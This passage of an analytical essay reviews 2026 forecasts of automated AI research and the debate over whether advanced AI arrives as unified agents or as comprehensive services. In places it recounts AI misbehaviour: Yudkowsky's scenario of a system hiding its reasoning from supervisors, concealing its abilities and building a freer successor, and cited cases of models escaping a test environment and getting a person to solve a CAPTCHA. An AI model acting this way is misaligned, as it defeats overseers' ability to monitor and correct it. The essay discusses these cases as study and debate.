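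A constant gap only delays arrival. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at Kokotajlo's rate. A widening gap would be worse for these forecasts, because progress on benchmarks would be a poor guide to progress on real work. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did. Redwood Research estimates a smaller gap and sees no rapid growth in it.

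### From task length to research speed

By August the AI Futures Project preferred a different measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). A threshold is easier to set for coding uplift than for time horizon, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

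The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now U, doubles its excess over one every d months, and must reach V, the wait is

months = d × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

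The result is sensitive to the current uplift, which is hard to measure. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 4, which gives September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study, was 1.04, which gives spring 2030. METR thought that study's results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. But self-reports can be too high. In an experiment with early-2025 tools, METR found that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, while believing it made them faster.

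The full August forecasts combined uplift, time horizons and company revenue, and each forecaster then adjusted the result using their own judgement. All the forecasts assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development.

| Forecaster | Automated coder: median before April | Median in April | August: 10% | August: 50% | August: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
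| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

These three people share a model and most of their evidence. Their 10% dates fall within five months of each other, but their 90% dates span forty years. They disagree mainly about how late the date could be if the trend doesn't hold.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

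None of the August forecasts had good evidence on the fourth decision, how much AI was already speeding up AI research. METR supplied some in November, after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

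The public evidence centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

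It also matters whether the acceleration is a single jump, which adds a fixed amount of progress, or a steeper slope, which keeps adding more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit one jump at the release of Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. The unreleased models that METR saw make that reading much harder to defend.

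METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders mostly have to trust METR's judgement on the 80%, though they can debate the 1.9 figure using published scores.

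### The November forecasts

Five days later, the AI Futures Project published new forecast dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. (If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the most aggressive forecast, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

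All the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching this point before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65%.

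They reached these dates by several routes.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
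| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the five measurements are not independent. They rely heavily on data from one company, and the fourth method uses the same staff reports as the second for one of its two dates. The first three methods also leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their forecasts could easily be too late.

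The full model's date, February 2027, is the least convincing. To get it, the forecasters discarded every run that did not fit METR's finding, which was most of them. Someone who gets a noisy report of an event they thought very unlikely should become less confident in both the report and their earlier view. If the overall acceleration was really 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues also could not firmly establish why their model had failed, so the runs that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons.

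### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that for overall progress to double in speed, AI must boost researchers by much more than double. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's best guess for the boost needed by now is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold. A naive extrapolation of a feedback loop that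 strong leads to superintelligence within a year.

This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that only labour increased. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by a factor of only 1.46. Once the calculation includes the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR's finding about training compute does not settle the question, because research compute also includes the compute used for experiments. The distinction matters because an acceleration that depends on buying more chips will slow when a company cannot get them.

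In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who wrote one of the models that the AI Futures Project consulted, now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate all AI research, but only moderately more likely that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. For an explosion to happen, better AI must supply much more research labour, that labour must produce much more research even if compute is fixed, and the research must produce better AI in turn. METR's report is strong evidence for the first link. On the second, Davidson thinks the report rules out the most pessimistic views about compute bottlenecks, because progress doubled while only labour accelerated. That inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right about research compute.

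### The case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone should be confident of a particular date. In *Broad Timelines*, a spring 2026 Forethought essay, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold, which is much higher than an automated coder, because most plans to influence the outcome need to take effect before AI reaches it.

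One of his arguments is that well-informed people from many fields have looked at the evidence and still give dates decades apart. A narrow forecast therefore requires assuming that nearly everyone who disagrees is wrong, when on average they are right as often as the forecaster. His other argument is that the best-known advocates of early dates have broad forecasts themselves. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo thought AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was more likely to arrive in 2028 than in any other year. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. Quoting any single year from that forecast would mislead most listeners.

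The argument from disagreement is weaker if new evidence leads the experts to agree. Some of them did change their forecasts after METR's report. Ord had given 2032 as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median forecast for AI that learns on the job like a person. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and Naam published his attack on the whole method two weeks after METR's report. Informed people still disagree, though now more often about whether something will take one year or ten than whether it will take ten or fifty.

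Ord expressed further doubts in a July interview with Robert Wiblin. He thought AI improving itself would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, although he considered one credible and could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. He thinks a lot depends on whether progress comes mainly from many small improvements, which current models may be able to make, or from rare creative ideas, which they have not shown they can produce.

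Ord also expects a delay after the research succeeds. He compares a newly trained superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate, who would be the best candidate for any entry-level job but would lack the experience needed to run a newspaper or a large company. He estimates that reaching a senior level could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool their experience, but they can't learn from events that haven't happened yet. METR's findings are weak evidence against such a delay, because they concern well-specified tasks inside an AI company.

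### How past forecasts scored

Most forecasts about the past two years predicted slower AI progress than occurred. Benjamin Todd compared predictions by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
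| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The 2054 date comes from the partly released fourth round of Katja Grace's survey. The median researcher's forecast was nearly three decades too late. Even Todd, who expected rapid progress, had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%. Company leaders were the main group to forecast progress too early, and they were only slightly off. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

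These misses come mostly from areas where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The record of underestimating AI progress in mathematics and coding is therefore a good reason to move forecasts of automated research earlier, but a weaker reason to move forecasts of economic transformation earlier.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, their estimate was 70 to 90% of that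 pace.

The predictions behind those averages varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. In February the authors judged that AI's contribution to research speed was behind schedule, but by November, going by METR's figures, it was five months ahead. That measure matters most to the scenario's ending, and it changed so much in nine months that an average across all the predictions was a poor guide to it.

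At the other extreme, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. Their milestone is AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, with enough chips, power and robots to do it at scale. They listed ten conditions and multiplied the probability of each, given the ones before it:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

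The first three factors are the chances of developing suitable algorithms, AI that learns faster than people, and running costs below $25 an hour. The next two are the chances of producing cheap robots and vastly expanding chip and power production. The remaining five are the chances of avoiding delay from regulation, deliberate caution, war, pandemics and economic depression.

Nobody can score this forecast until 2043, and progress in software alone does not refute it. Setting the first two factors to 1 raises the result only to 1.7%, and setting the third to 1 as well raises it to about 10%. But the later factors depend on when the earlier steps succeed. If the algorithms arrive in 2028 rather than 2042, there are 15 years left to build robots and chip factories, perhaps with AI doing much of the engineering. The 46% for chips and power has to average over early and late success, so it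 should rise if the software arrives early. The paper's most lasting point is that affordable AI that does nearly all human work is much harder to achieve than AI that does brilliant research.

### Which dates have moved

Forecasts of when AI research will be automated have moved earlier and closer together, at least among people who base them on measurements. In August, the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for an automated coder ranged from late 2027 to early 2030. By November, all its forecasters expected the harder milestone of a superhuman researcher in 2027. The closer agreement deserves less trust than the shift to earlier dates, because it rests largely on one company's partly redacted data, while evidence that progress has beaten expectations comes from many sources. Mowshowitz gives 2027 a little under even odds and would be surprised if nothing close had arrived by the end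 of 2028, a position that seems easier to defend than a confident forecast of 2027.

Forecasts of when AI will beat top experts at virtually everything have moved earlier but remain wide. In the spring, Kokotajlo's own forecast was about a 10% chance by 2027. The November range of 35 to 65% is several times higher, but it still leaves roughly a one-third to two-thirds chance that such AI arrives in 2028 or later.

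Early dates for transformative AI have become more likely, but late ones remain possible. METR's report contains little about how long factories, hospitals and governments will take to change, and Ord's century-long interval reflects that kind of doubt. Karnofsky's definition may bring the date closer, because one of his tests requires only that AI could do all the scientific work behind a transforming technology. A superhuman AI researcher might pass that test almost at once if the technology is AI itself. Ord's definition would still require the world's rate of progress to double, which could take many more years.

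## Whether advanced AI arrives as agents or as services

Even if we knew exactly when transformative AI would arrive, we still wouldn't know what form it would take. It could be a unified agent or a wide range of specialised services. Research on how two unified systems could bargain may help little if a ministry that uses a thousand services makes the real decisions, and vice versa. Much of the debate about form took place before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so we can check it against the systems of 2026.

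### The agent picture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did most to establish the older picture. They worried about a single AI system with general ability and long-term goals that cover the whole world. Such a system can improve itself by doing AI research, and each improvement helps it make the next. If this happens quickly, the first system to start will soon be far ahead of everyone else. The system also has reason to gather resources and resist control, because almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach with more resources and if nobody switches the system off. The standard example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

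Such a system could emerge without anyone designing it. In a 2017 comment, reproduced in the discussion under the 2023 forum post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Yudkowsky imagined how this might happen. A company trains a research system to obey orders safely, and the system learns to predict what its supervisors want to hear. The programmers shut down six visible attempts by the system to hide its reasoning but miss a seventh. The system then conceals some of its abilities and builds another agent that improves itself more freely. Eventually it reshapes the universe around a goal that grew out of a training signal.

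In this picture, one system will have general ability, improve itself, have open-ended goals, and outpace all its rivals. Some of these claims could turn out to be true and others false.

### Drexler's case for services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thought this picture was modeled too closely on human minds. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed a model called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which advanced AI is a growing range of services that perform tasks.

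Drexler started from the fact that AI systems come out of research and development, which consists of tasks such as designing a network, adjusting its training and testing the result. If AI gradually becomes able to do all human tasks, it will gradually become able to do these, and progress will speed up. By 2017 this had already begun on a small scale, with researchers using automated searches to find better network designs and training algorithms.

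Developers can sustain this feedback loop by using AI tools to make better AI tools, without an agent that improves itself. Each finished product stays as it is until someone replaces it. A translation system, for example, does not need AI development tools. Developers can also learn faster by pooling experience from many products than any one product could learn alone. A maker of self-driving cars can pool millions of miles of experience a day. Drexler concluded that a self-transforming agent would be harder to build and would add nothing that developers needed.

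No single service does everything, but one of them is the development of new services, so the collection can grow to cover any task. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler remarked that the "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as the "general" in AGI.

Each service does a limited task with limited time and resources. Drexler's favourite example is a superhuman translator, which would need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives because books are about such things. It would still only take in text in one language and return text in another. On this view, a system can know a lot about the world without having ambitions about it. It can also be competent without continuing to learn. People call a child intelligent for being able to learn and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems. In machine learning these abilities are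 separate, because developers can train a system and then freeze it.

Drexler also argued that strong optimisation makes a service safer. A developer who rewards a translation system for both quality and efficiency penalises any computation that does not improve the translation. The argument depends on the developer measuring the right things, and it applies better to translation than to running a company, where almost any action might help.

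CAIS includes some agents. In the talk, Drexler was inclined to call a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world and is best thought of as directed toward goals. Self-driving cars qualify, and so would many useful military systems. But Drexler expected their tasks to stay bounded. A strategic planning service would offer a commander several options, with different trade-offs between military effect, civilian deaths and foreign opinion, and the commander would choose.

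A collection of rational agents can also act in ways that no single rational agent would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two rational players both defect, but a single agent that controlled both players and cared about their total payoff would never choose that outcome. A collection may still act like a single agent if its members share a goal or take orders from the same owner.

CAIS is partly a forecast and partly advice. Drexler accepted that someone could eventually build the dangerous kind of agent, but expected high-level services to come first, to reduce the demand for such agents, and to help contain any that appeared. The containment argument depends on a reasonably long gap between the arrival of these services and the arrival of such agents. Critics asked why anyone would wait, when they could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans and give both access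 to the internet.

### Whether tools become agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that competition would push developers from tools to agents. It mainly argued against Karnofsky's earlier suggestion that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user.

Part of the argument for agents is economic. People want to reach their destination, and directions are only a means to that. Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to do a task and a person takes one minute to check it. Dropping the check makes the process only 11% faster. If a later AI does the same task in ten seconds, dropping the check makes the process seven times as fast. The check may also stop helping. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, human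 players at first contributed a lot by choosing among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system think and learn. A system can choose which parts of an input to examine, which data to train on and when to stop calculating. Medical researchers benefit similarly when they end a trial early because the answer is already clear. An agent can always behave like a tool by taking no outside action, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The argument also doesn't show whether agents or tools would be cheaper or safer.

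*Tools want to become agents* adds that a planning tool might itself recommend turning it into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan that uses all their resources, those resources include the AI, and the best plan may be to put the AI in charge.

These arguments count more against Karnofsky's tools than against Drexler's services. A self-driving car chooses its own actions without asking for approval, yet its task ends at the destination. Economic pressure can remove step-by-step approval without producing a system that has unlimited goals. On human control, Drexler replies that people can set aims and monitor results without approving every action, and that those at the top can keep the strategic decisions because strategy unfolds slowly and they will not want to give up power. That is plausible for a general planning a campaign over months, but less so for a trading firm whose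 rivals react in a fraction of a second.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that even strategic decisions would stay with people. Once a chief executive cannot improve on one AI's advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. It could then combine its AI services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

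### Whether services merge

Ngo's main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks do not divide neatly. To write the comments on CAIS, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it while writing, and it is not obvious how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the comments. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need the same abilities, it may be more efficient to build them into one system, especially one that picks up new tasks quickly. Any services that remain separate need a coordinator, and one that can direct them towards any large project needs broad knowledge and long-range planning, which CAIS was supposed to avoid concentrating in one place.

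The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised Drexler's report in 2019, reached a similar view from the record of machine learning. He expected services to come first, because they need less data and computing power. He expected integrated systems to replace them later, because researchers had repeatedly found that a single network trained on a whole task beat a system of separately designed parts. Shah agreed that a modular system would cope better with situations unlike its training. He also argued that an integrated system might be opaque without having long-term goals, two issues that the debate tended to conflate. Connecting a planner to an executor, in his view, would not by itself train the combination to pursue a goal of its own.

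Drexler replied that nobody can train one system "end to end" on everything, because "everything" is not a single task. In the talk, he asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and a tennis-playing robot. He expected few direct connections between such subjects. He argued that any mechanism that links them inside a unified agent should work just as well between separate services, where people could inspect it.

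Two years later Shah refined the forecast. At any given time, people would handle the most complex tasks with structured systems. As data, models and computing power grew, integrated systems would take over those tasks, and people would build new structured systems for harder ones. On this account, neither form permanently replaces the other, at least until AI reaches roughly human level.

In *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, found Drexler's picture persuasive but had doubts. He compared the services to a car, a crane and a gun, which engineers built as separate machines, whereas evolution had to combine running, lifting and fighting in one body. But planning a defence against nuclear attack has few past examples to learn from and seems to need common sense drawn from many subjects. Developers might instil this common sense by training systems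 in simulated worlds, a process rather like the evolution that gave people their drives. If this makes agents easier to produce than services, developers might build them early without realising it. Alexander also expected people eventually to want the dangerous kind of agent because it would be more effective, and could not see why Drexler disagreed.

Alexander and Drexler were closer on misuse. Drexler worried more about what people would do with powerful services than about what the services might choose to do, and his report lists bad actors and addictive products among the risks. Alexander thought the report gave these risks little space. He also raised a problem that, like misuse, doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. The AI researcher Paul Christiano was concerned that AI might become much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks or profits, than vague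 ones, such as giving users something of real value.

Ngo also argued that researchers should concentrate on unified agents unless work on services is much easier. Systems of services might cause a catastrophe, but Ngo thought agents were much more likely to. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, which is more than the 4.5 points removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths. The conclusion depends on these invented figures, and Ngo was less confident in this argument than in the others.

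Ngo and Drexler disagreed less about the near future. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. That could meet Karnofsky's definition of TAI, depending on which jobs were replaced and at what cost. Someone who agrees with Ngo should therefore take seriously the possibility that TAI arrives as services and unified agents come later.

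### A survey that asked about both forms

Most timeline surveys don't ask what form AI will take, but *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) did. The researchers approached people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. Participants estimated when AI systems could collectively do a given percentage of the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. They then answered the same question about a single broadly capable system. The researchers treated the first question as close to CAIS and the second as close to AGI.

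The table gives the median answers, in years from 2018. The last column subtracts the 10% figure from the 90% figure.

| What AI can do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, systems collectively | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 23.5 |
| 90% of tasks, systems collectively | 10 | 25 | 50 | 40 |
| 90% of tasks, one broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 45 |
| 99% of tasks, systems collectively | 25 | 50 | 99 | 74 |
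| 99% of tasks, one broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 | 70 |

At 90% of tasks, participants expected the collective milestone about seven years sooner and were slightly less uncertain about it. At 99%, the median dates were the same and the spread was slightly larger for the collective milestone, although a six-year gap remained when Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined the individual forecasts into curves. So the finding that narrower forms will arrive earlier and more predictably holds best for the less demanding milestones.

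The wording also guarantees part of the result. The collective question did not exclude general systems, so one broad system that could do 90% of tasks would meet both milestones at once, and a consistent forecaster could never put the collective milestone later than the single-system one. The seven-year gap at 90% is still informative, but it shows only that participants gave narrower systems some chance of getting there first. Anyone sure that a single system would get there first should have given the same date for both milestones.

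Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, so the first row comes closest to their threshold. Its median date is 2028, while the median for a single system that does 90% of tasks is around 2050. Anyone who counts services as transformative therefore has to allow for earlier dates. This strengthens the case for starting research early, provided the research also applies to services.

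### General models changed the question

Drexler published the report a month before OpenAI released its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. According to the 2023 forum post, many readers took CAIS to mean that someone would train a new model for each task in the economy, using as little computing power as possible, and that automation would spread from the tasks that needed the least computing power to those that needed the most. This approach makes sense when training takes little computing power, but it is extremely wasteful when good performance takes around 10²⁵ operations. Companies instead train one large "foundation model" on a broad range of data and adapt it to particular tasks with a small fraction of the computing power.

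Drexler has accepted part of this criticism. In 2023 he acknowledged that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) he writes that he had no idea how strong and general these models could become.

*Orchestrating Intelligence* nevertheless argues that specialisation will return, mainly because of cost. Training cost grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so

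training cost ∝ parameters × text ∝ parameters²

A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore costs a hundredth as much to train. For the price of one model with 500 billion parameters, a company could train 100 models with 50 billion each, for ten times as many parameters in total, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each, for a hundred times as many. Drexler expects large general models to specialize in coordination, passing work to smaller specialist models.

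The arithmetic is right, but it overstates the advantage. If every small model has to learn grammar and common sense before it can learn a specialty such as cardiology, much of the extra capacity will hold duplicate knowledge. Ngo's point about shared abilities applies here too. Adapting an existing general model avoids some of that duplication, but then the specialists are variants of one general system.

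Drexler's best example is Biomni, a research system from a group at Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. The system does far more than any of its parts could, as CAIS would suggest, but one general model decides which parts to use. Drexler's evidence that industry as a whole is moving this way is weaker, because it comes largely from an AI-written summary that he had not checked and tells readers not to cite for facts.

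Drexler is more confident in his *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published around the start of 2026. He argues that systems with many components now dominate, and that "agentic" products organise work on tasks rather than pursue goals of their own. For important projects, he recommends copying human institutions. Several AI systems would propose competing plans, others would criticise the plans, people would choose among them, and specialised systems would do bounded parts of the work while others monitored it. He now calls the framework an analysis of options rather than a prediction, which makes it harder for events to disprove.

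### The two pictures in 2026

Drexler was right that most people would first meet powerful AI as a group of increasingly good services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits him in *Import AI 441* with realising this before ChatGPT (Clark, 2026). Companies do sell their models as services, but one general model can translate, write software and give legal advice, whereas Drexler had expected separately developed systems. The agent picture was more accurate about generality but less accurate about what a general system would be like, because language models acquired wide knowledge by predicting text before anyone had given them much ability to act.

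Developers soon gave them that ability. *AGI isn't just a technology* recounts that it took only weeks in 2020 for someone to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it autonomous. Access to the internet, plugins and virtual machines followed. By late 2026 people could buy personal agents that act through their own accounts. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's Dots, for example, can send email and make purchases. As Gwern expected, this happened because a system that can act is more useful. A RAND report on the economics of AI describes a range from purely assistive tools to autonomous agents that can replicate themselves, and products like Dots fall between the two.

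Drexler's account of self-improvement has held up better. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic involves staff using AI to develop the next models, not a model that rewrites itself. The 2023 forum post, replying to Yudkowsky's scenario, had predicted much the same, that AI would assist researchers and people would gradually become less necessary. People are still needed, but if research could run without them, much of the practical difference would disappear, because the research could accelerate as fast as a self-improving agent whether or not any single system changed itself.

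No single system has advanced rapidly from human level to far beyond it, leaving all other developers behind. *Welcome to April 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter, reports that Bostrom was most surprised by the long period of roughly human-level AI, which had lasted three to five years. A long period at that level gives other developers time to catch up, though it does not rule out a sudden lead later.

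Large teams of agents are harder to classify. According to a September report in Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. From the outside, the team was a service, since it had a defined task and delivered a result that others could check, but it was made up of many agents working towards one goal. Shah's moving boundary describes this case better than either original picture, because the developers used an elaborate structure for a problem at the limit of what AI could do. If Shah is right, a later model may solve comparable problems alone, and people will organise teams for harder ones.

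*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, takes seriously the possibility that general intelligence will first arise from many interacting systems, none of which has it alone. As in CAIS, generality is a property of the group, but the members are agents that deal with one another, and no single company needs to have designed the whole. Suppose one firm's agent finds a promising drug, then hires a second firm's agent to plan the trials and a third firm's agent to raise the money. Each developer could test its own agent thoroughly and still learn little about what the three can do together. A forecaster who watches only for one model to pass an AGI test might also miss general intelligence that arises this way.

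### What the evidence has not settled

It is still unclear whether an AI agent given a limited task will take only limited actions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them on harder problems. It cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test, and another that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Both systems found unexpected ways to reach a goal that someone had assigned. These cases are evidence against assuming that limited tasks produce only limited actions, but not evidence that either system had a long-term goal of its own, which the agent picture also requires. Drexler maintains that drives such as self-preservation depend on how developers design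 and use AI, and that high ability does not make them inevitable.

People also disagree about whether many copies of one model amount to one agent or many. In the discussion of the 2023 post, a critic of CAIS pointed out that all copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values, with nothing obvious to divide them into factions. The post's author replied that instructions can change how each copy behaves, and that nobody had yet observed large groups of copies coordinating. Groups of agents now exist, but a team that one company assigns to one problem has little reason to split. Two copies of a model working for rival companies would be a better test, since they share their training but have different instructions.

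The history since 2019 gives only limited support for the idea that early decisions can settle which form AI takes. Companies chose general models over specialised ones because they were cheaper for the results they gave, not after a debate about safety, and Drexler's warnings would have had to outweigh that saving. How people use a finished model is easier to change. A company can let one agent plan, approve and make a purchase, or it can leave the approval to a person or a different model. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists when people would want agents among the questions Drexler leaves open. For each such use, the answer depends partly on how much separate approval slows a company down, which researchers can measure now.

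## Whether cooperation can fail under each form of AI

The 2020 agenda can leave the form of transformative AI open only if cooperation could fail under any form. Clifton claims that it could fail with both agents and services. But the type of system does not determine how many powerful actors there will be. Ten states could each control a unified agent, or one state could control every service. Conflict takes at least two parties, so the premise is more doubtful in a world with one dominant actor than in a world of services.

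| Case | Players | Why promises may fail | What a player may hide | What could prevent conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several powerful agents | AI systems with goals of their own or goals set by different owners | A system may rewrite itself or build a successor that ignores the deal | Its abilities, goals and earlier commitments | Inspecting each other's code and hardware |
| Rivals with powerful services | Governments, armed forces and companies | A breakthrough may shift the balance of power after the deal | How advanced its services are and what it is still developing | Treaties, monitoring and human approval of drastic steps |
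| Many interacting agents | Thousands of agents working for different users | The parties may never meet again, and nobody may punish a breach | Whom an agent works for and how it has behaved elsewhere | Shared rules, reputations and enforceable contracts |
| One dominant actor | A dominant state, company or AI system, and everyone else | Nobody can hold the dominant actor to its word | Its intentions | Limits on its power that others set before it becomes dominant |

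*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures by what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents fail to work together even though they have the same goal. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when other people don't want them to, as when competing sellers keep prices high.

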